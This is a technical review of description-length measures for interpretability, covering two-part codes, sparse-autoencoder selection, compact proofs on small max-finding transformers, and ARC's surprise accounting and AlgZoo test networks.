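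*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) points out that a shared architecture also acts as a prior, giving shorter codes to hypotheses that are simple for that kind of network. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) partly addresses the arbitrariness that Grünwald warned about by noting that the shortest messages under any two universal codes differ in length by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the data. A universal code must be able to express every possible computation. A code that lists active directions and rounded coefficients is far from universal, so the guarantee doesn't cover the SAE totals above.

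In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) write the length of an explanation E as |E|_B, where B is the background theory the receiver already accepts. They distinguish this length from the number of entities in the explanation and from the length of the shortest program that could generate it. Counting entities is the least informative of the three because, like L0, it treats a simple entity and a very complicated one as equal.

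Ayonrinde and Jaburi also borrow the physicist David Deutsch's idea that a good explanation should be hard to vary. They formalize this as the logarithm of the probability the explanation assigns to the data, minus the explanation's complexity. If both are in bits, this is the negative of a two-part code's total length. An explanation is hard to vary when no small edit to it would shorten the code.

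Nothing so far limits how much the receiver can compute. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) includes such a limit in its definition of interpretability. Each concept must have the same meaning for the user as it has in the model, the concepts must fully determine the model's output, and they may combine only in ways that the user can feasibly reason about. By this definition, someone who has all the weights may still need an explanation. The second condition rules out any residual that affects the output.

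### Adding up the cost of each component

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, try to account for both the network and the person reading the explanation. They draw a network as a diagram of boxes joined by wires, where each box stands for a function. The diagram can change as long as the functions still combine to give the original behaviour. Treating that behaviour as the data, they split its description length as a two-part code does:

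L(behaviour) = L(explanation) + L(behaviour | explanation).

The first term is the explanation's complexity. The second measures its faithfulness by how much information is needed to correct the explanation so that it matches the network. In principle, the residual therefore adds to the total code length. In practice, they set a tolerance and look for the least complex explanation within it, reasoning that the network's exact behaviour is known and contains no noise.

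Gauderis and colleagues also require more than matching outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention two published explanations of the same network that both seemed valid but proposed incompatible mechanisms, so matching behaviour may not be enough to choose between explanations. Gauderis and colleagues therefore want the explanation to be detailed enough to reconstruct, to within the tolerance, every component it covers. They argue that this also recovers the behaviour of the whole. That follows if the tolerance is zero, but with a positive tolerance, errors can grow as they pass through the network. For example, if nine components in a row each double the error they receive, an error of 0.01 at the start becomes about 5 at the end.

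The complexity term has two parts:

- Representation cost is the number of bits needed to describe the diagram and the function in each box.
- Interpretation cost is the number of bits needed to describe how those functions translate into terms that a person understands.

Gauderis and colleagues calculate how many bits it takes to represent a small linear classifier that takes 64 input features and scores two animals and two colours. They count 8 bits for each parameter and 16 for each box or wire.

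| Diagram | Boxes and wires | Parameters | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One map from all inputs to all outputs | 3 | 256 | 2,096 |
| Separate animal and colour heads, both reading a shared bottleneck | 10 | 208 | 1,824 |
| The same, but the colour head no longer reads the bottleneck | 9 | 200 | 1,744 |

The third diagram is the shortest of these and the easiest to follow, because the animal and colour calculations no longer mix. It could be shorter still, because the classifier is linear and the bottleneck and animal head can merge into a single map with 64 parameters. That leaves 7 boxes and wires and 128 parameters, or 1,136 bits. The ranking also depends on how many bits are assigned to each box, wire and parameter. At less than about 1.7 bits per parameter, the single large map would take fewer bits than the third diagram.

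The main theorem is that representation cost plus interpretation cost is an upper bound on the length of the shortest description of the explanation. The proof has two steps. First, describing the whole network takes no more bits than describing its parts and how they fit together. Second, describing the explanation takes no more bits than describing the network and the method for translating it into human terms.

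Researchers can calculate the representation cost, which makes the bound useful as something to minimise. But an upper bound can fall while the quantity it bounds stays the same or rises. Suppose one diagram has a bound of 1,824 bits and another has a bound of 1,744. The shortest explanations could still be 900 bits for the first and 1,100 for the second. The theorem doesn't establish how close the bound is to the length of the shortest explanation, so it can't show that the diagram with the lower bound has the shorter explanation.

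It also doesn't give the interpretation cost. Gauderis and colleagues describe it as subjective and acknowledge that researchers have explored it less than representation cost. A simpler diagram reduces the total only if it saves more bits in representation than it adds in interpretation. Going from the second diagram to the third saves 80 bits, so the new parts must add fewer than 80 bits of interpretation. The researchers judge that separating the two calculations doesn't make them harder to interpret, which is plausible here, but they didn't measure it.

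They address the problem by choosing a code that gives shorter descriptions to networks that are easier to interpret. If the code ranks networks in order of how easy they are to interpret, any change that shortens a network's description also makes the network easier to interpret. This guarantee depends on the ranking being right, and to check the ranking, a researcher would have to know which networks people find easier to understand. In an extended abstract, Gauderis and colleagues also suggest that what counts as interpretable may depend on the observer's computing capacity, whereas standard description lengths assume a receiver with unlimited capacity.

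### How short can a complete explanation be?

Jenner's intuition was that a faithful description can't be much shorter than the network's parameters. Suzuki and Wang (2026) prove a related limit in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, but it depends on the complexity of the network's task rather than the number of parameters. They call an explanation completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to compute the network's output probabilities to any precision, which leaves no residual. The definition also covers internal activations if they are added to the output.

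For an input x and an output y, let Q(y | x) be the probability that the network gives to y, and let ℓ be the length of the explanation in bits. Let C(y | x) be the length of the shortest program that produces y from x, known as the conditional Kolmogorov complexity. Then

−log₂ Q(y | x) + ℓ + 2 log₂(ℓ + 1) ≥ C(y | x) + c,

where c is a constant that doesn't depend on the network, x or y. The reason is that a completely faithful explanation gives the receiver Q, which makes it possible to decode y from a message of about −log₂ Q(y | x) bits. The explanation and that message together form a program for y, so they can't be much shorter than the shortest one. The small logarithmic term covers the cost of marking where the explanation ends.

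The inequality has the form of a two-part code, but its correction term measures how badly the network predicts the world, since the explanation makes no errors. Suppose the correct outputs for some task have an average complexity of 10,000 bits, and the network's predictions leave 2,000 bits of surprise. Ignoring c, an explanation of the network on a single input must average nearly 8,000 bits, or about 1,140 characters at 7 bits each. An explanation covering all inputs must be at least as long as the longest single-input explanation, up to a constant.

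The limit is informative only when the complexity of the outputs is well above the network's surprise. For a random string of 1,000 coin flips, the complexity is about 1,000 bits, but an ideal network's surprise is also 1,000 bits. The inequality then allows an explanation of almost no length, and "fair coin flips" is a complete one. Suzuki and Wang show that the two quantities aren't always close. They can't calculate the gap for ordinary language, because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, but they hypothesize that the gap is large, since no one managed to generate good text before large language models.

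The constant c depends on what the receiver already knows. Suzuki and Wang fix the program that interprets explanations before they choose c. If that program already contained a copy of the network, a one-character instruction to run the copy could be a complete explanation. The inequality would still hold, but c would be negative, with a magnitude close to the length of the network's description, and the limit would be uninformative about that network.

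Suzuki and Wang conclude that, in most applications, researchers should give up complete faithfulness and explain the parts of a network's behaviour that matter for the task. The theorem supports giving up complete faithfulness if the gap is large, but it can't be used to decide how much to leave out, because it doesn't cover explanations with errors. An explanation that tolerates a small residual might be slightly shorter than a complete one or a hundred times shorter, and they leave that question to future work.

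### The words that label the features

An SAE gives the receiver numbered directions and their coefficients. A person also needs to know what direction 4,071 means, and the usual bit counts don't include that information. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) defines the labelling task as choosing, for each direction, a set of words from a fixed vocabulary, which suggests a simple way to count the bits in a label. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, each word takes about 15.6 bits, so a five-word label takes 78 bits. Labels for 16,384 directions take about 1.3 million bits, roughly 1 percent of the 125 million bits for the dictionary.

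A label takes so few bits only if it is accurate and the reader already understands its words. Counting length alone would favour vague labels, because "things" takes a fifth as many bits as a precise five-word phrase. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) guards against this when filtering labelled features by instructing the judge to be cautious about labels such as "things", "terms" and "important words", and to accept a list of words only if they describe a single property.

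A two-part code could handle vague labels by counting the bits needed to correct their errors along with the length of the label. For a direction that is active on 1 percent of tokens, encoding when it is active takes about 0.081 bits per token without a label, or 81,000 bits over a million tokens. Suppose a reader uses the label to predict which tokens activate the direction, marks 1 percent of them, and is right about half of those. The corrections then take about 55,000 bits. A perfect label would need no corrections, and a vague label such as "things" would probably save almost nothing. Over a million tokens, a label's accuracy therefore affects the total far more than its length does.

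This is a second residual, between the words and the direction's activations, and it can be large even when the SAE's FVU is low. Sharkey's agenda made the same distinction. He wanted to judge the accuracy and length of both the mathematical description and the account of what its parts mean.

The number of bits needed to convey a label's meaning also depends on the reader. A chemist may already understand "chiral centres", but someone who hasn't studied chemistry needs a definition, which could take hundreds of bits. If a direction tracks a pattern that has no name, the sender has to define the pattern for every reader, and for some patterns the definition might be longer than the 768 numbers that specify the direction.

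## Small systems where the bits can be counted

Researchers can only estimate most of the quantities in a two-part code for a language model. But in a network with a few thousand parameters or fewer, they can sometimes check every input or follow every step of the calculation, which lets them measure both the explanation and what it leaves out.

### Proofs about the largest of four numbers

In the debate over Sharkey's agenda, one participant suggested treating an explanation as a formal proof. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) does this for 151 small transformers, each trained to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each transformer has one attention head, no MLP sublayers and 8,320 parameters. The transformers average 99.92 percent accuracy over all of the about 16.8 million possible inputs.

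The attention head in these networks gives each number a weight that grows by a factor of about 3.4 for every step up in size, so the largest number usually gets most of the weight. The head then copies the numbers into the output in proportion to their weights.

A proof in this setting is a calculation on the network's weights that guarantees a minimum accuracy. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies and measured the length of each by counting its arithmetic operations. The table gives rounded averages for four of them.

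| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 99.92% | 1.1 billion |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| Sub-cubic, with a cheaper treatment of attention | 2 million | 31.6% | 4,000 |

The brute-force proof runs the network on every input. The cubic proof, whose length grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, uses the network's structure. Gross and colleagues show that if such a network is right on certain inputs with at most three distinct numbers, it is also right on the inputs that mix those numbers. The sub-cubic proofs also use the finding that the attention a number receives depends on its size and very little on the other numbers.

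The last column counts the free parameters needed to describe the network's behaviour if the proof's assumptions about its structure hold. For brute force, that is one for each of the 64 output scores on each of the 16.8 million inputs. Shorter proofs generally leave fewer dimensions unexplained, which supports the idea that understanding a network makes a shorter proof possible, but they also guarantee lower accuracy. The cubic proof is about four million times shorter than brute force, and its guaranteed accuracy is less than 5 percentage points lower. The next sixteenfold reduction in length lowers the guaranteed accuracy by another 25 points.

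### Why worst-case errors add up

The shorter proofs guarantee less because Gross and colleagues have to assume that the parts they leave unexplained take the worst possible values, even if no real input would produce those values together.

Suppose one part of a network adds y to a score and another part subtracts y, where y can be anything from 0 to 10. The total effect is always zero. Bounding the two parts separately means allowing for y to be 0 in the first part and 10 in the second, which gives a worst case of −10. Gross and colleagues reduced this kind of loss by moving the average effect of one part into the other before bounding what remained. This raised the sub-cubic guarantee from 34.9 to 70.2 percent with about the same number of operations.

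Gross and colleagues couldn't always find such a rearrangement. The attention scores come from multiplying four matrices, and a single component describes the product well because it is about 620 times as large as the next. But when they approximated each matrix separately and allowed for the worst combination of the leftover errors, the error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the accuracy guarantee worthless.

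When many small errors add up, the worst-case total can be much larger than the typical one. If 100 components each shift a score by 0.01 in an unknown direction, the worst-case shift is 1, but if the directions are random and independent, the typical shift is about 0.1. Proving that the errors don't line up takes extra work, and Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short reason why they don't.

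The guarantee still partly reflects how accurate the explanation is. For proofs that replace the attention scores with a single pattern, the guarantee tended to be higher in networks where that pattern fitted better, even at the same proof length. The guarantee also depends on how cleverly the researcher handles the errors, as the rearrangement shows. A proof's length and its guarantee are still separate scores in different units, so, like L0 and the FVU, they can't be added into a total.

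### Estimating errors instead of bounding them

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research group, funded the work on compact proofs but considers proofs unworkable for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes a looser kind of argument called a heuristic explanation. The researcher assumes that parts of a network are unrelated unless someone has pointed out a relation, and makes a best estimate on that basis. People reason this way when they expect a tenth of the digits of π to be zeros, although nobody has proved it. The estimate can turn out wrong if someone finds a pattern.

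Gabriel Wu (2024), in *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, tried this on a similar transformer that outputs the largest of ten different numbers. He followed the distribution of each quantity through the network and treated quantities as independent where he had no exact way to combine them. He estimated that the network gives the right answer an average probability of 0.99992, and the measured value was 0.99990.

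That is far closer than the short proofs get, but it was an easy case, since the network is almost always right. Wu also tested 100 copies of the network with random noise added to every parameter. His estimates for these copies were about 2.5 percentage points too high on average, which a valid lower bound can't be. The estimates also fell when he tracked the distributions more finely, so the result depends partly on the method's settings.

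### Surprise accounting on a Boolean circuit

ARC scores heuristic explanations with surprise accounting, which measures both parts in bits:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behaviour given the explanation.

The first part counts the facts about the network that had to hold for the explanation to apply. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour still is given those facts. ARC compares the first part to the length of a proof and the second to the tightness of its bound.

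ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. Its top and bottom halves each have seven AND or OR gates arranged in a tree, and both read the same eight inputs. A final OR gate combines their results. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 input combinations. The table gives the bits for four explanations, each adding to the one before.

| What the explanation points out | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total |
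|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| The pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each output could equally well be TRUE or FALSE, so 256 TRUE outputs carry 256 bits of surprise.

The final gate could have been an AND or an OR, so specifying OR takes one bit. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three quarters of the time, so each TRUE output carries log₂(1/0.75), or about 0.415 bits. The total is 106.25 bits if all 256 inputs give TRUE.

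The third explanation compares matching positions in the two halves. At the eight positions where the circuit's inputs enter, one half always has a NOT gate where the other doesn't, so the first signals in the two halves are opposites, with a correlation of −1. At the seven later positions, counting the pair of wires into the final gate, the halves are always the same. Checking 15 positions adds 15 bits. If the AND and OR gates were random, the correlation would halve at each of the three layers, to −0.125 at the final gate. Both signals would then be FALSE slightly less often, and the chance of a TRUE output would rise from 0.75 to 0.78125. The remaining surprise is 256 × log₂(1/0.78125), or 91.17 bits.

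The fourth explanation adds that wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR, and vice versa. That takes seven bits, one for each pair of gates. By De Morgan's laws, swapping ANDs with ORs and negating the inputs negates the result. The bottom half is therefore always the opposite of the top half, so one of the two must be TRUE and no surprise remains.

The NOT pattern takes 15 bits to state and removes 15.08, so it is hardly worth stating on its own, but the pattern of AND and OR gates would be useless without it. If the NOT gates were random, the signals in the two halves would be as likely to agree as to disagree, and the chance of a TRUE output would stay at 0.75. Adding the seven bits for the AND and OR pattern directly to the second explanation would therefore raise the total from 107.25 to 114.25. Together, the two patterns take 22 bits and remove 106.25. Anyone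 who tries patterns one at a time and keeps only those that clearly lower the total could therefore miss the best explanation.

### Why not choose a circuit that is always TRUE?

The two-part sum looks like MDL. When a reader asked how they differ, Jacob Hilton of ARC answered that MDL selects a model for a dataset, while surprise accounting evaluates an explanation of a given model. If the data are the 256 inputs with their outputs, MDL would select a much simpler circuit that ignores its inputs and always outputs TRUE. That circuit describes the behaviour perfectly but doesn't explain why the original circuit behaves that way.

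The two methods also treat structure in the circuit differently. A circuit of this shape takes 45 bits to write down, because each of its 15 gates could be AND or OR and each of 30 places may or may not have a NOT. Someone who already knows the pattern needs only 22 bits. The pattern would therefore make a code for the circuit 23 bits shorter, whereas surprise accounting adds those 23 bits to the total for an explanation that relies on the pattern.

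Both methods depend on a choice of what to count as likely. Specifying the final OR gate takes one bit only because ARC compares the circuit with others in which AND and OR are equally common. If all 16 two-input gates were equally common, it would take four bits. Hilton acknowledged that much of ARC's surprise accounting is still ambiguous or informal, so it still has the arbitrariness that Grünwald warned about in two-part codes.

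### How many bits should an explanation take?

ARC compares the total surprise with the amount of optimization that produced the behaviour. Both can be measured in bits. Picking the best of about a thousand random candidates, for example, applies about 10 bits of optimization. If the two figures match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation.

In the circuit they do match. ARC built it by choosing the seven gates and 14 possible NOTs of the top half at random, then making the bottom half the negation of the top. That fixed 21 choices in the bottom half, and the final OR gate and its matching inputs fixed two more, for a total of 23.

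Nobody knows how many bits of optimization training applies to a network. The number of bits in the network's weights is an upper limit, because training can't do more than fix every bit. Wu took the budget for his transformer to be roughly its number of parameters, about 8,500. He hadn't added up the surprise in his explanation but strongly suspected that it was over budget. An estimate can therefore be very accurate and still fail as an explanation if it relies on too many separate facts about the weights.

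### Three networks from AlgZoo

In January 2026, ARC released a collection of tiny trained networks, with 8 to 1,408 parameters, as test cases for interpretability. ARC's *AlgZoo* defines fully understanding a network as estimating its accuracy by reasoning from its structure, with total surprise no greater than the number of bits of optimization used to select the network.

The case study uses recurrent networks, which read a sequence one number at a time and update a small set of hidden values. ARC trained them to give the position of the second-largest number. The smallest network has 10 parameters and reads two numbers, so it only has to find the smaller one. It makes an error on about one input in 13,000.

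This network's choice depends on the sign of a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where x₀ and x₁ are the two inputs. The coefficients a₀ and a₁ are positive and vary across six regions of the input plane. In four regions, the network is right as long as the correct coefficient is the larger one. The other two regions lie around the line x₀ = x₁, and their coefficients must be nearly equal. They match to about one part in 2,048, which implies an error rate close to the measured one.

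ARC adds up the surprise as follows:

- 14 bits for the signs of the 10 parameters and for whether each of four of them is larger or smaller than 1 in size
- 4 bits for which coefficient is larger in each of four regions
- about 22 bits for the two near-matches, at 11 bits each, since 2,048 is 2¹¹

The total is about 40 bits, and almost no surprise is left in the behaviour. More than half of those bits come from the near-matches, which also determine the accuracy. If the coefficients matched only to one part in 64, the explanation would take about 10 fewer bits, but the network would make an error about once in 400 inputs.

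ARC judges that 40 bits plausibly equals the optimization used in training, since training probably had to make those coefficients nearly equal. This is the weakest step in the argument, because ARC didn't measure the optimization separately. At 32 bits per parameter, the weights give an upper limit of 320 bits, which is too high to settle the question.

Checking every region works only for very small networks, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth and the surprise would soon exceed the number of bits in the weights. For the next network, which has three inputs, 32 parameters and 98.5 percent accuracy, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks. The researchers think they more or less fully understand this network, but they are less sure than they were about the first.

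The largest network in the case study reads ten numbers, has 16 hidden neurons and 432 parameters, and is 95.3 percent accurate. ARC found that several neurons compute recognizable features. One approximately holds the largest number so far, excluding the latest, and others hold the largest number when one recent input is left out. Such leave-one-out maxima are useful for the task. For the sequence 3, 9, 7, they are 9, 7 and 9, and the smallest, 7, is the second-largest number in the sequence.

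ARC used this idea to build a network by hand with 22 hidden neurons and 99 percent accuracy. The hand-built network's accuracy is 3.7 percentage points higher than the trained network's, so the two must give different answers on at least 3.7 percent of inputs. The hand-built network shows that the features are enough to do the task well, but doesn't show that the trained network relies on them alone. ARC couldn't match most of the trained network's neurons to those in the hand-built one, and 11 of the trained network's 16 neurons had mostly dense connections that the analysis didn't cover.

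The features it did find are approximate, and the researchers didn't deal with the approximation error, which is larger for more complicated neurons. They therefore have no adequate estimate of the network's accuracy from its structure, and no total to compare with the bits of optimization.

One reader of the post fitted a simple formula, based on the largest and second-largest numbers so far, to four of the neurons. The formula explained 99.2 percent of the variance in their activations, but the reader had only partly worked out how the weights produce the pattern and hadn't studied 10 of the other neurons. Another reader, Keane, sorted the neurons into groups such as "comparators" and "wave neurons" and studied how the network behaves given which neurons are active at each step. ARC encouraged Keane to turn this account into an estimate of accuracy, which would mean deducing the correlations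 from the weights instead of observing them. By ARC's standard, an FVU below 1 percent on some of the neurons therefore doesn't amount to an explanation of the network.

### Comparing an explanation with random sampling

Because full understanding is so hard to reach, ARC increasingly judges an estimate by its squared error for a given amount of computation. The obvious baseline is random sampling, or running the network on many random inputs and counting how often it is right. For the 432-parameter network, 10,000 random inputs would typically give its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. ARC's open challenge is to match that precision by using the network's structure, with the same amount of computation. An estimate could be close by luck, so ARC suggests averaging the squared error over many noisy copies of the network.

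ARC's *Competing with sampling* turns this into a general conjecture, the matching sampling principle. For any network, there should be an explanation that lets a structural estimate do at least as well as sampling. A first version allowed the explanation to state the answer, so ARC instead requires good estimates, on average, for many randomly chosen questions about the network.

This test no longer rewards short explanations. The explanation can be about as long as the network's parameters and doesn't have to be human-readable. The test measures whether the explanation, with all its errors, produces a useful number. This makes the test easier to apply than surprise accounting, but it doesn't show whether a simpler explanation would do as well.

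ARC has made most of its progress on networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate a network's average output by calculating the mean, covariance and more complicated statistics of each layer from those of the previous layer. They compared their methods with sampling that used the same amount of computation, on networks 256 neurons wide. Their best methods had roughly 1,000 times less squared error than sampling at two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times less at four. At eight layers, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling.

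This approach suits random networks because it assumes the weights have no structure beyond what someone has pointed out, which is true of random weights. Training adds structure, and the guarantees no longer hold. For trained networks, Wu and colleagues suggest splitting the weights into a structured part and a random part. The random part would be a residual, and a researcher could estimate its effects statistically without correcting it number by number or assuming the worst case. They leave this to future work.

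In mid-2026, ARC opened a contest for better methods, again on random networks. In the announcement, ARC described the same task for trained networks as "challenging, even for tiny models". One participant reported a score 4.2 times better than sampling on 50 test networks in an unreviewed write-up, *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026). The method runs every network on the same carefully chosen set of inputs, so its success isn't evidence that anyone understands the networks better. In an overview from the same year, an ARC researcher acknowledged that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial case in which a network has structure to explain.

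### From 432 parameters to a language model

ARC argues that language models can easily do the tasks in AlgZoo, so anyone who hopes to understand a language model fully should first be able to understand the networks in AlgZoo. This argument is reasonable for full understanding, but it has less force against researchers who want only a partial account, such as which features contribute to one answer, because such an account can be useful without predicting the network's overall accuracy.

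The small cases also have advantages that language models lack. Each has a precise task and a simple input distribution, either uniform or Gaussian. Gross and colleagues could compare every short proof with the exact accuracy because there were only 16.8 million inputs. GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 6 × 10¹⁸ four-token sequences, and no formula gives the probability that a person would write each one. Accuracy is also less well defined when many continuations of a text are acceptable.

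If a language model has 100 million parameters of 16 bits each, the upper limit on its optimization is 1.6 billion bits, and an explanation could meet ARC's standard while being far too long for anyone to read. Part of the explanation might be a list of memorized facts. ARC accepts a lookup table as a good enough explanation of them if no other explanation has lower total surprise.

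## Choosing sparse autoencoders by description length

ARC's tests require an account of a whole network, which nobody can yet give for a language model. A more modest use of description length is to compare several SAEs for the same activations. Anyone who trains an SAE must choose the dictionary size and how many directions may be active on each token. A larger dictionary generally lowers the error at a given L0, so error and L0 don't show when to stop adding directions.

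### The bounce at the true number of features

In May 2023, researchers at the AI company Anthropic suggested in a short note in *Circuits Updates* that description length could identify the right size for an SAE. An SAE with too few directions misses some features, while one with too many splits a single feature into pieces. The researchers had no satisfactory definition of a feature and no reliable way to tell how many to look for. They proposed defining features as "the simplest factorization of the activations", which might solve both problems.

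Factorizing here means writing a table of activations A as the product of two other tables, S and D. Each row of S lists the coefficients for one activation, and each row of D is one dictionary direction. To measure simplicity, the researchers sorted the numbers in each table into 100 bins by size and assigned each number −log₂ q bits, where q is the share of the table's numbers in the same bin. If 90 percent of the numbers in S are zero, each zero takes about 0.15 bits, while a number in a bin with 0.1 percent of the table's numbers takes about 10 bits. A larger dictionary adds numbers to D but can make S sparser, so the total may be lowest at an intermediate dictionary size.

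The researchers tried this on synthetic data. They generated sparse vectors, randomly projected them into 32 dimensions, and tried to recover the original structure with many dictionary sizes and penalty strengths. Dictionaries with the true number of features had the lowest squared error for a given amount of total information, so the solutions "bounced" at that size on a plot of the two quantities. These dictionaries also matched the true directions most closely.

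Anthropic presented the result as preliminary but thought that similar bounces in real data would be significant evidence of real features. The total includes the dictionary but not the error, which is scored separately. This caused no trouble on the synthetic data, because the right dictionary size was best at every level of error. If a small dictionary had been best at high error and a large one at low error, the plot wouldn't have shown which to use.

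### Selecting an SAE in five steps

Ayonrinde and colleagues turned the idea into a selection procedure. They call the SAE it selects an MDL-SAE.

1. Choose a tolerance, either for the reconstruction error or for the language model's loss with the SAE swapped in.
2. Train SAEs with different dictionary sizes and L0 that all meet the tolerance.
3. Round the coefficients more and more coarsely until the error exceeds the tolerance, to find how many bits each one needs.
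4. For each direction, measure how often each rounded value occurs, including zero, and calculate the entropy, Σ −p log₂ p. Add up the entropies of all the directions.
5. Choose the SAE with the smallest total.

The entropy is the smallest average number of bits needed to send a value when the receiver knows how often each value occurs. A direction that is active on 1 percent of tokens has an entropy of 0.081 bits per token if its coefficient is the same whenever it is active. If the coefficient takes 32 different values equally often, each active token needs another 5 bits, which raises the average to 0.131. L0 is the same in both cases.

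Adding up entropies one direction at a time ignores relations between directions, so a code that used them could be shorter. Ayonrinde and colleagues accept this so that they can explain each feature separately. They require that the explanation of several active features together be the sum of their separate explanations, a property they call independent additivity. Without it, a person would have to check how the features in each pair affect each other's meaning, and a dictionary of 25,000 directions has far too many pairs for that, about 312 million.

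The total in step 5 leaves out the dictionary, which the sender transmits only once, and the residual, which the tolerance limits. If all the candidates have nearly the same error, leaving out the residual should barely change their ranking, though a different tolerance could still change which one ranks first. A reader asked whether one SAE might be better at a low bit rate and another at a high one. One of the researchers expected this to happen at a fixed precision but hadn't tested it rigorously.

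### Strokes in handwritten digits

Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the procedure on MNIST, a standard dataset of small handwritten-digit images. They trained SAEs on the images themselves, usually for more than 1,000 passes through the data, and aimed for a mean squared error of 0.0150. Rounding each nonzero coefficient to about 5 bits changed the error by about 0.0001, which is roughly how much the error varied among the SAEs they compared.

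They found three regimes:

| SAE | What takes up most of the bits | What the directions look like |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow dictionary, high L0 | The values of many coefficients | Dots and small fragments of digits |
| Intermediate | Neither cost dominates | Pen strokes that several digits share |
| Wide dictionary, low L0 | Identifying the active directions | Nearly whole digits |

The SAEs of intermediate width had the shortest descriptions. Choosing by L0 alone would have favoured the wide dictionaries, whose directions resemble stored examples. Dividing a digit into strokes is more useful, because a few strokes can combine into many shapes. Ayonrinde and colleagues compare this minimum in description length to Anthropic's "bounce" and note that their own data weren't synthetic.

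This is the fairest of their comparisons, since the SAEs all had about the same error. It is still a small test. The inputs were pixels instead of a network's activations, and the researchers judged the directions by eye.

MNIST is also small enough that the bits needed to describe the dictionary matter. Each image has 784 pixels, so a dictionary of 1,000 directions at 5 bits per number takes 3.9 million bits, or about 65 bits for each of the 60,000 training images. A dictionary of 10,000 directions takes about 650 bits per image. Including these bits would make the wide SAEs look even worse and could move the minimum towards a smaller dictionary.

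### When two features should become three

SAEs with larger dictionaries often divide a feature into narrower ones. Researchers call this feature splitting. Some splits capture a real distinction, but others only add unnecessary directions, such as dozens of features for the letter "P" in different contexts. Ayonrinde and colleagues use a small example to show how description length can limit wasteful splits.

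Suppose there are two yes-or-no features, A and B. An SAE can represent them in two ways:

- With two directions, one for A and one for B. Both are active when A and B occur together.
- With three directions, one for A alone, one for B alone and one for A and B together. At most one is active at a time.

The two versions reconstruct the activations equally well. If A and B ever occur together, the three-direction version has the lower L0, because it uses one active direction for those inputs instead of two. But its description isn't always shorter. The table shows the case where A and B each occur on 10 percent of inputs.

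| A and B occur together on | L0, two directions | L0, three directions | Bits, two directions | Bits, three directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of inputs (independent) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| 5% of inputs | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.938 | 0.859 |

The shorter code keeps A and B as two directions if they are independent, but gives their combination its own direction if they often occur together. In this example, the two codes are equally long when A and B occur together on about 2.5 percent of inputs.

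The codes differ in length because we add up the entropy of each direction separately. Both dictionaries distinguish the same four situations (neither feature, A alone, B alone, and both), so a code that sent the situation as a whole would take the same number of bits for either dictionary, 0.938 in the first row and 0.848 in the second. Description length therefore gives a reason to prefer one dictionary only if we also require that a person can read each direction separately, which L0 doesn't capture either.

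A code can relax that requirement a little by using a hierarchy. Ayonrinde and colleagues give the example of "animal" and "bird". A conventional SAE might have one direction for birds and another for all other animals. A hierarchical code first sends whether an animal is present and, only if one is, whether it is a bird. If 10 percent of inputs mention an animal and 3 percent mention a bird, the hierarchical code takes 0.557 bits per input, against 0.560 for the separate directions. This saving is small, but selecting by L0 would rule out the hierarchical code because its L0 is 0.13 rather than 0.10.

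A preference for short codes can also lead to directions that mix unrelated concepts. Mencattini and colleagues trained a toy SAE with three directions, of which two could be active at once, on data with four concepts. The SAE started with nearly one concept per direction, but training rotated the directions until they mixed concepts, because that reduced the error. They also prove, under their toy model's assumptions, that if the most accurate SAE at a given L0 mixes concepts, an SAE that doesn't mix them needs a higher L0 to be as accurate.

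One score measures how closely each direction matches a single concept. It counts a direction for "A and B together" as a mixture, even when A and B occur together so often that combining them shortens the code. Neither this score nor code length measures whether a direction is easy to understand. A direction for "New York" may be more useful than separate ones for "new" and "York", while a direction for two topics that merely share a web page may be confusing.

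### Equal scores, different explanations

One of the MDL-SAE researchers later argued that L0 and error can fail to pick out a single explanation even when the dictionary and the activation are fixed. Suppose the dictionary contains three directions, f₁, f₂ and f₃, and that f₃ = f₂ − 3f₁. Then

f₁ + f₂ = 4f₁ + f₃.

Both sides represent the same activation with two active directions, so their L0 and error are equal. But a person who reads the labels gets "f₁ and f₂" from one side and "f₁ and f₃" from the other. If the labels were perfect, the two readings might mean the same thing, but small mistakes in a label can make them very different. The researcher calls this incoherence.

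A brief search found an approximate case in an SAE for Google's Gemma 2 model. Both labels for one pair of directions were about symbols, while the alternative pair included a label about expressing inability. But f₃ was about f₂ − 0.01f₁, so f₂ and f₃ are almost the same direction and shouldn't have unrelated labels. The example is therefore better evidence that automatic labels are unreliable than that L0 is a poor score.

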